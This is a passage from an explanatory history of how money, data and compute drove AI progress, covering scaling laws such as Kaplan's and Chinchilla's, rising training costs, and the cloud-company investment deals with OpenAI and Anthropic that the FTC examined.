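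No one had labelled these pictures by hand. An algorithm had assigned 375 million labels from the text around the images, links between web pages and users' feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Some photographs of tortoiseshell glasses, for instance, carried the label "tortoise". Sun and colleagues trained a network on the collection for two months with 50 graphics chips. They then trained it further on smaller, standard datasets and compared it with the same kind of network without the extra pictures:

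| Test | Without Google's collection | With Google's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object (correct first guesses) | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Finding and outlining objects with boxes (average precision, out of 100) | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| Marking which pixels belong to each object (average overlap with the right answer) | 73.6% | 76.5% |

To see how the gain depended on the amount of data, they also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. They did this for the second and third tests only. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, N:

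performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(N)

The constants a and b depend on the test. Going from 10 million images to 100 million adds b points, and the next b points would take another 900 million images. Sun and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau at 300 million. They attributed the plateau in an earlier study, which used 100 million Flickr photographs, mainly to its older, smaller networks. In their own tests, the largest network gained 3 points in finding objects, while a network with a third as many layers gained 1.87.

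Some of the improvement may have come from extra computing rather than extra data. Each network saw every image in its sample about four times, so the one with 300 million images got thirty times as much training as the one with 10 million. Sun and colleagues thought they had, if anything, underestimated the value of data, because they completed only four of the ten planned passes in two months. Either way, a company needed the images, the computers and a large network together to get the full benefit.

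The gains were also modest. Using about 250 times as many photographs as ImageNet's main training set raised the share of correct first guesses by 1.7 percentage points. But records from Google's image search had made a network better at general visual tasks, which weakens the objection that a company's data is useful only for its own product.

### Researchers leave the universities

Companies hired far more than a few famous researchers. Eastwood, in *Study*, summarises data that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in 2023. About 20% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in the early 2000s, compared with nearly 70% by 2020. Companies' hiring of AI researchers from university faculties rose eightfold after 2006. The move to industry may have slowed more recently. A summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 22% rise in new AI PhDs in the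 United States and Canada from 2022 to 2024, with the new graduates going to academia rather than industry.

The change in who builds the leading models is even larger. Companies produced 11% of the largest AI models, measured by number of parameters, in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a broader list of notable models, which Epoch AI picks for their performance, influence or historical importance. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, and universities produced one on their own. Google, including DeepMind, has made the most since 2014, with 191, more than twice as many as Meta in second place.

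Universities could not match the companies' budgets. Eastwood notes that US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, as much as Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because DeepMind's 2019 accounts record a write-off of about that much in loans that had built up over several years. Ahmed and Thompson's broader worry applies even if the gap was smaller. If researchers and computing are concentrated in companies, fewer people are left to teach the next generation or to study questions that make no money, such as whether a commercial model treats people fairly.

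It is less clear whether the move made AI improve faster. The companies paid people who would probably have worked on neural networks anyway, so part of their spending changed only where the research happened. But the spending may also have sped up progress, because the companies gave these researchers data and machines that universities lacked, and the researchers' work was influential. Papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI* (2023), although this may partly reflect which researchers the companies chose to hire. Google and Facebook also gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software that most academics came to use for building neural networks.

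Companies could not always keep the researchers they had bought or stop rivals from using their work. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, and rivals were free to use it. They trained their best version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which many university departments could have afforded.

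## 2018 to 2022: computing power becomes the main thing money buys

The transformer was cheap to train, and in 2017 a good idea could still matter more than a large budget. Over the next five years, researchers gathered evidence that more training compute alone could improve a language model by a predictable amount. This gave large companies a reason to spend far more on a single model than anyone had before.

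### OpenAI's count of training compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", estimated how much arithmetic had gone into training well-known AI systems. It gives the amounts in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

OpenAI used two methods and checked one against the other where it could. The first counted operations. AlexNet's training took 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with about 4.5 billion operations per image, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days in total. The second multiplied the chips' peak speed by the training time and assumed that they ran at about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, which trained on two gaming cards for five and a half days, this gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

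AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, used about 300,000 times as much compute in 2017 as AlexNet had in 2012. Across the systems OpenAI selected, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled about every two years, a rate that would have produced only sixfold growth from 2012 to 2017. OpenAI thought compute grew faster mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, though chips had also become faster. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

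OpenAI chose famous systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes record-setting runs, not AI research in general. OpenAI itself listed exceptions, including the transformer, which needed about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. One or two extreme cases can also easily distort a trend line drawn through a small number of runs, and this one soon proved too steep. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a later report also titled *AI and Compute*, calculated that the trend implied a model trained with 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time OpenAI released GPT-3, its large language model, in 2020. GPT-3 took about 3,600, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used two and a half years earlier.

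Later estimates, based on larger datasets, were lower. In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute had doubled every six months since the beginning of deep learning, or fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for the leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Over five years, tenfold yearly growth multiplies compute by 100,000, fivefold growth by about 3,000 and fourfold growth by about 1,000.

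Even fourfold growth was much faster than the fall in the price of computing, so developers had to spend more every year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs rather than to more or better chips.

### Microsoft's first billion dollars

OpenAI, until then a non-profit, acted on its finding in March 2019 by setting up a company that could accept investors' money, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, the first and smallest of its investments in OpenAI. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would spend much of the money renting Microsoft's machines.

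Six weeks before the announcement, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email became public in 2024, with large parts blacked out, through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had at first been dismissive of the large AI projects at OpenAI and Google, but had become "very, very worried" after looking into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

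Scott's example was BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters that Google had published in 2018. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. By the time it finished, Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Microsoft already ran one of the world's biggest clouds, but it lacked machines connected and organised for training one large network, and people who knew how to use them. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted to do the deal.

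Scott was writing privately to the people who would make the decision, so his email is better evidence of motive than a press release. Still, one redacted email cannot show how much this fear mattered compared with, say, the hope of selling more cloud computing. The email also shows that Microsoft did not need proof that larger models would be profitable, because it was enough that Google seemed to be getting ahead.

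In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics chips. Lohn and Musser describe the system needed to train GPT-3 as effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world.

### A formula for what compute buys

The most influential argument for spending more came in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained many language models, mostly transformers, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion.

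They measured each model's error by its loss, the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3. Better predictions lower the loss, but never to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

When a developer chose the best model size for its budget and had enough data, the loss followed a simple formula, now called a scaling law:

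L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The table shows this calculation for a series of budgets. The costs use Lohn and Musser's figure of $450 per petaflop/s-day for rented Google chips running constantly at full speed, so real costs would have been higher.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Minimum cost | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
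|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | $4,500 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | $45,000 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | $450,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | $4.5 million | 1.68 | 19% |

These are poor returns by most standards. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, which is about a million. But the returns were reliable, because the law held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. A developer could train some small models cheaply and extrapolate from them to estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it. The details of the network's design made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and the loss changed by only a few percent. A company that wanted a lower loss could therefore buy more chips instead of waiting for a better design.

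The weak point is that customers don't pay for a lower loss in itself. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, and that researchers still had to check whether it led to better performance on useful tasks. GPT-3 was encouraging because it could write passable computer code, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The scaling law did not predict this skill or what it would be worth to customers.

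Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to divide a budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They found that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling experiments, and trained it on 300 billion tokens. Other developers built even larger models with about the same amount of text.

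Kaplan and colleagues noticed that if text grew that slowly, the loss they predicted from compute would eventually drop below the lowest loss that the amount of data allowed. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though it could be ten times higher or lower, and said that their laws must break down there or earlier. They speculated that a model of that size might have learned everything that text could reliably teach it. Developers have since used far more compute than that. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that using more compute in initial training still improves models. Part of the explanation is that the advice about data was wrong.

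### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022, a DeepMind team showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute, and did so in three ways:

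- They trained models of many sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. Small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and large ones because the budget ran out before they had seen enough text. The best size was in between.
- They fitted a formula to all the results, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text.

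The formula shows what had gone wrong. If a developer keeps D at 300 billion tokens, the third term stays the same size, no matter how many parameters the model has.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which is that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The best model size is proportional to C^a and the best amount of text to C^b:

| Estimate | a (parameters) | b (text) | Tenfold compute should buy |
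|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | A model 5.4 times larger, 1.9 times the text |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 0.50 | A model 3.2 times larger, 3.2 times the text |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, second method | 0.49 | 0.51 | A model 3.1 times larger, 3.2 times the text |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method | 0.46 | 0.54 | A model 2.9 times larger, 3.5 times the text |

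To test this at full size, the team trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute DeepMind had used for Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Because Chinchilla had four times as much training text, it was more likely to have seen some test material during training, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of simple text prediction, where this matters most. They had only this one pair of large models to compare.

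Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' different result to the schedule that controls how large the adjustments to a model's parameters are at each stage of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. In work summarised in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), later researchers pointed to the small size of Kaplan's models, the exclusion of some of their parameters from the count, and the way each run started. Other teams have confirmed the main result, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data and is lower with better text.

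Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a 3.7-fold saving in compute by 2023. A model with a quarter of the parameters also costs about a quarter as much to run per use, which became important once developers had millions of customers. More spending reliably lowered a model's loss only if the developer knew how to divide the compute between model size and training data. Gopher, for example, was a worse model than DeepMind could have trained for the same money.

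Text, however, became scarce. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of GPT-3's size should have had 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. A thousandfold increase in compute now called for about 32 times as much text, compared with six or seven times under the old advice. The internet held a limited amount of text, however many chips a company bought. Hoffmann and colleagues also expected larger datasets to help only if the data was of high quality, and warned that collecting trillions of tokens from the web would bring in more private information and abusive language. Developers therefore had to put money and staff into finding and filtering text as well as into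 computing.

### What a training run costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated what developers paid to train 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it was released. Because hardware is still useful after a training run, they counted only the value it lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. On this basis, the cost of a leading model's final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead produced almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, but costs about twice as high.

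The most expensive run they found was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The run cost about $40 million, but buying the hardware for it would have cost about $800 million. A developer without a rich partner would have had to raise twenty times the cost of the run before starting, which helps to explain why OpenAI needed Microsoft.

These figures leave out salaries and experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that computing was the largest expense by 2023, with staff not far behind. Computing hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of the total, research staff for 29% to 49% if their equity in the company is counted, and energy for 2% to 6%.

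Costs have probably risen faster since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were growing 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other estimates that compute grows fivefold a year and that each dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year, which together imply that spending grows about 3.4-fold. At the older rate, the cost of the largest training run would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to $1 billion around the start of 2027, as Cottier and colleagues projected, but at the newer rate it would have reached $1 billion in late 2025.

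### Forecasts that the money would run out

Carey (2018) soon pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that OpenAI's trend could not last. The largest experiment at the time, AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. If the compute used grows about tenfold a year while its price slowly falls, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend this to ten years.

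The trend did end within that time, but not because companies had reached their limit. Carey had expected them to reach it by early 2023, when the most expensive known run was GPT-4's, at about $40 million, or one five-hundredth of $20 billion. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was also wrong. He had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. Carey's ceiling was also much too low, because it was based on the budgets of 2017, which were a small fraction of the capital spending that the companies planned for 2026.

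Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the exercise in more detail in January 2022. Extending OpenAI's trend at constant prices, they found that the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Halving prices every two years would delay the latter date only to May 2027. They thought chips would run short too, since by the end of 2025 one model would need every graphics chip in every data centre for three years. Another obstacle was coordinating thousands of chips, which some experts doubted could go much further. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

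This was correct about tenfold growth. Lohn and Musser's trend line would have required about 5 billion petaflop/s-days by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which used roughly a thousandth of that. But they also inferred that progress would soon depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on much more compute, and they advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing. That inference and advice have held up poorly. Growth slowed only to around fivefold a year, and engineers learned to coordinate far more chips. The largest system Lohn and Musser described had 4,480 graphics chips, while the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

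In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 came out, Andy Jones argued the opposite. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital goods, so any of them could easily afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger, and perhaps one 1,000 times larger as hardware costs fell. Jones looked for other obstacles but found none that was decisive. The chips used to train GPT-3 amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, and the world's books alone probably contained the 10 trillion tokens that a model 1,000 times larger would need. Jones feared that such projects were months away.

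Jones correctly predicted the spending but expected it too soon. Nine months later there was no sign of a project on that scale, and Jones admitted that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than expected. Google's largest language model of 2022, PaLM, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 70 times GPT-3's compute, and Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Google had invented the transformer and could have paid for a model of GPT-4's size in 2020, but few executives at the time believed that a larger language model would earn back a billion dollars. It took the success of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 to change their minds.

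## 2023 to 2024: ChatGPT and the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free test version. The model behind it was a refined successor to GPT-3, and Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released to the general public. Demand for ChatGPT was unexpectedly high, reaching 100 million users within two months by one widely quoted estimate.

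### "The race starts today"

Google had the most to lose, because a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI in January 2023. On 7 February it presented a version of its Bing search engine that ran on an OpenAI model, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today." Speaking about Google, he told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

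Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day earlier. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. In April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

Microsoft's Bing never took much of Google's search traffic, but both companies kept raising their spending. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. He reasoned that Google could find other uses for spare data centres. A company that thinks this way will spend heavily even if it is unsure of the returns, and its rivals have the same reason to do so.

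Nvidia reported $3.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to January 2023 and $18.4 billion for the same quarter a year later. Epoch AI treats this as a one-off jump, after which Nvidia's AI sales grew by about 70% a year. The hyperscalers' capital spending has grown at the same rate since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

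### One billion dollars through a cloud partnership

OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, needed cash and chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google could supply both. Chips were so scarce in late 2023 that some developers waited months to rent them.

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered the five companies to hand over their contracts and internal documents. The staff report that followed, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), blacks out many names and figures but still gives the best inside view of the deals. They generally work like this:

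1. The cloud company buys shares in the developer, or lends it money that can later turn into shares.
2. The developer promises to spend much of the money on renting the cloud company's machines. If the investor pays in cloud credits instead of cash, the developer can't spend them anywhere else.
3. The cloud company buys chips to provide the service and records the developer's payments as revenue.
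4. The cloud company also gets the right to sell the developer's models to its own customers, and often a share of the developer's revenue.

Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for 10% of a developer. The developer spends $800 million on renting the cloud company's servers and $200 million on staff. To provide the servers, the cloud company spends $500 million on buying them and $100 million on electricity and technicians. For simplicity, this example assumes that the servers wear out during the contract.

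| Transaction | Amount | Does it pay for labour, equipment or power? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys shares in the developer | $1 billion | No, it only moves money between the two |
| Developer rents machines from the cloud company | $800 million | Only through the next two rows; the other $200 million is the cloud company's profit |
| Cloud company buys servers | $500 million | Yes |
| Cloud company pays for electricity and technicians | $100 million | Yes |
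| Developer pays its staff | $200 million | Yes |

The two companies could announce a $1 billion investment, an $800 million cloud contract and $500 million of new servers, a total of $2.3 billion. The real spending would be $800 million, and the other $200 million of the original investment would have returned to the cloud company.

The servers exist and do train models, but the accounting makes the cloud company's results look better. Buying shares isn't an expense, so the $1 billion doesn't reduce its profit, while the rental contract adds $800 million to its revenue and $200 million to its profit. If a later investor values the whole developer at $30 billion, the 10% stake is worth $3 billion on paper, and the cloud company may be able to book a $2 billion gain without receiving any cash. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026,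 according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft instead records a share of OpenAI's results, as om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) explains, and its OpenAI investment produced a loss of $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

Reselling the models creates another overlap between the cloud companies and the AI developers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that when a customer buys $100 of access to Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, the cloud company keeps about $16. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a marketing cost. OpenAI has complained to investors that this inflates Anthropic's sales by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules allow it because Anthropic sets the price and provides the service.

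The cloud companies risked less than the headline sums. One wrote internally that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. One company has said publicly that separate teams decide on investments and cloud contracts, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among the reasons for its partnership.

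### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft had more control over its partner than the other cloud companies had over theirs. It was OpenAI's only cloud provider and the only other company that could sell OpenAI's models, and it had a licence to the underlying technology. OpenAI also reportedly pays it 20% of revenue, a figure neither company has confirmed. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Nadella said that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". The partnership raised Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the boom, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

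Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and promised another $4 billion in November 2024. In return for the first investment, Anthropic agreed to run its AI mainly on Amazon's cloud and to train it on thousands of Amazon's own chips, Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic* reported at the time. Amazon's customers got preferred access to the models, and Anthropic's engineers helped Amazon design its next chips.

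Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more, even though Anthropic's Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. If Claude did better than Gemini, Google would still own part of Anthropic and rent it computers. Neither Google's nor Amazon's shares in Anthropic carried voting rights.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
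|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment, January 2025 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's reported cloud commitment, January 2025 | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Later cloud commitment | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | $110 billion through 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Stake in autumn 2026 | About 24% | 14.7% | 13.7% |

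In the early deals, the cloud companies' investments came close to covering what AI developers had agreed to spend with them. Amazon's first $4 billion matched the $4 billion that Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud over five years, and Google's investment was smaller than Anthropic's commitment to it. Developers now have to get most of the money from other sources. By autumn 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Together, those investments cover only about 18% of the $224.5 billion that Anthropic has to spend with the two companies. Similarly, Microsoft had paid OpenAI a total of $11.8 billion by March 2026. It received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 alone, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones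 de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

Some of the money AI developers spend comes from paying customers, and some from investors who have their own reasons to keep the developers buying. Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, writes that Amazon's and Google's investments helped Anthropic indirectly by making other investors more willing to back it.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, tried to measure the overlap across the industry. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026) reports that the bank's researchers found 972 investment links among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. In deals making up 46.4% of the value, the investor and the company it backed also did business with each other. That figure includes the whole of each funding round, even money from investors with nothing to sell, so it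 greatly overstates how much money returned to investors as sales.

### The FTC's findings

The FTC's staff looked at exclusivity, access to information and the cost of switching clouds.

Microsoft's exclusive contract was public, but other restrictions were not. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not use earlier releases or better versions to attract customers to its own service.

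At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another described its partner as a "crystal ball" that showed what data centres would need in future. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Engineers from one partner sometimes worked inside the other. One company noted in internal papers the risk that cloud partners would end up "cloning" a developer's research. All three cloud companies were building competing models at the time.

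Switching cloud providers was slow even when no contract forbade it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google rent out their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on these chips must also rewrite some of its software if it leaves.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said the report showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called it a "nothing-burger". The critics are right that the staff did not show that anyone had broken the law or that customers had paid more. The staff said they had not done a full competition analysis, and much of the report is about what "might" happen. But the internal documents show that the cloud companies were more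 than passive investors.

### From one cloud to several

Microsoft's exclusivity lasted less than six years. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide, and the relationship became strained, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In January 2025 Microsoft settled for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not want to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

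By then OpenAI had also signed with Google and Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. OpenAI in turn expanded its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. Anthropic added Microsoft as a supplier in November 2025. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, which had grown to $44.9 billion by October 2026. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor.

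The FTC's staff had worried that AI developers would be stuck with one supplier. This has turned out better than they feared, but the developers are no freer to cut their spending. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it told investors that moving work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming". It also depends on the same three companies for sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

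### Effect on the pace of AI

The partnerships mattered most while the developers had little income. Anthropic's revenue was under $400 million in 2024, before it grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. By the end of 2024, Amazon alone had promised Anthropic about 20 times its revenue for that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI rented the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Few other investors in 2023 could have provided both the money and the computing power. Without the cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had to train smaller models or find a buyer.

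In exchange, the developers took on bills that they can pay only if sales keep growing. Anthropic had about $901 billion of purchase commitments and leases by late 2026, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. About $71 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Some of the investment also depends on results, including a further $20 billion from Google tied to performance targets. Sales can speed up research by funding more of it, but serving customers also uses chips and engineers' time that could have gone into new models.

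The FTC's documents give some support to sceptics' argument that the deals mainly moved activity from one company to another. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, so at least part of the investment replaced work the company might have done itself. Chips also moved between companies. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed graphics chips for short periods. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share.

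Big technology companies also made deals to hire people from AI start-ups. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google in frustration. Microsoft and Amazon hired the heads of two other start-ups, Inflection and Adept, in similar deals. These researchers were already working on AI, so the sums were not really new investment in it.

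This objection is strongest for 2023, when the supply of chips could not grow quickly. Even then, moving chips could make the best models improve faster, because 10,000 chips in one training run can produce a model that the same chips spread among 100 start-ups cannot. But whatever those start-ups would have discovered was lost. After 2023 the supply grew several-fold, which makes the objection much weaker. The partnerships cannot explain most of that growth, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

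Liu and Mishra argue in *Who's paying whom?* that financing from suppliers, especially Nvidia, lets companies build AI data centres sooner than they otherwise could. That is plausible, but companies that build sooner do not always build more overall. Foroohar recalls in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* that the network-equipment maker Cisco lent money to internet companies in the 1990s to buy its products. Many ordered more than they needed and could not repay the loans, and by 2001 Cisco's orders had fallen sharply. If AI developers' sales fall short of their commitments, they could likewise add less computing in later years, offsetting some of what they gained early.

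## 2025 to 2026: the scale of the building boom and how it is paid for

Cloud companies had to build data centres before they could serve the contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with them. By autumn 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were spending more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in, and were covering the difference by borrowing and selling new shares.

### Capital spending from 2022 to 2027

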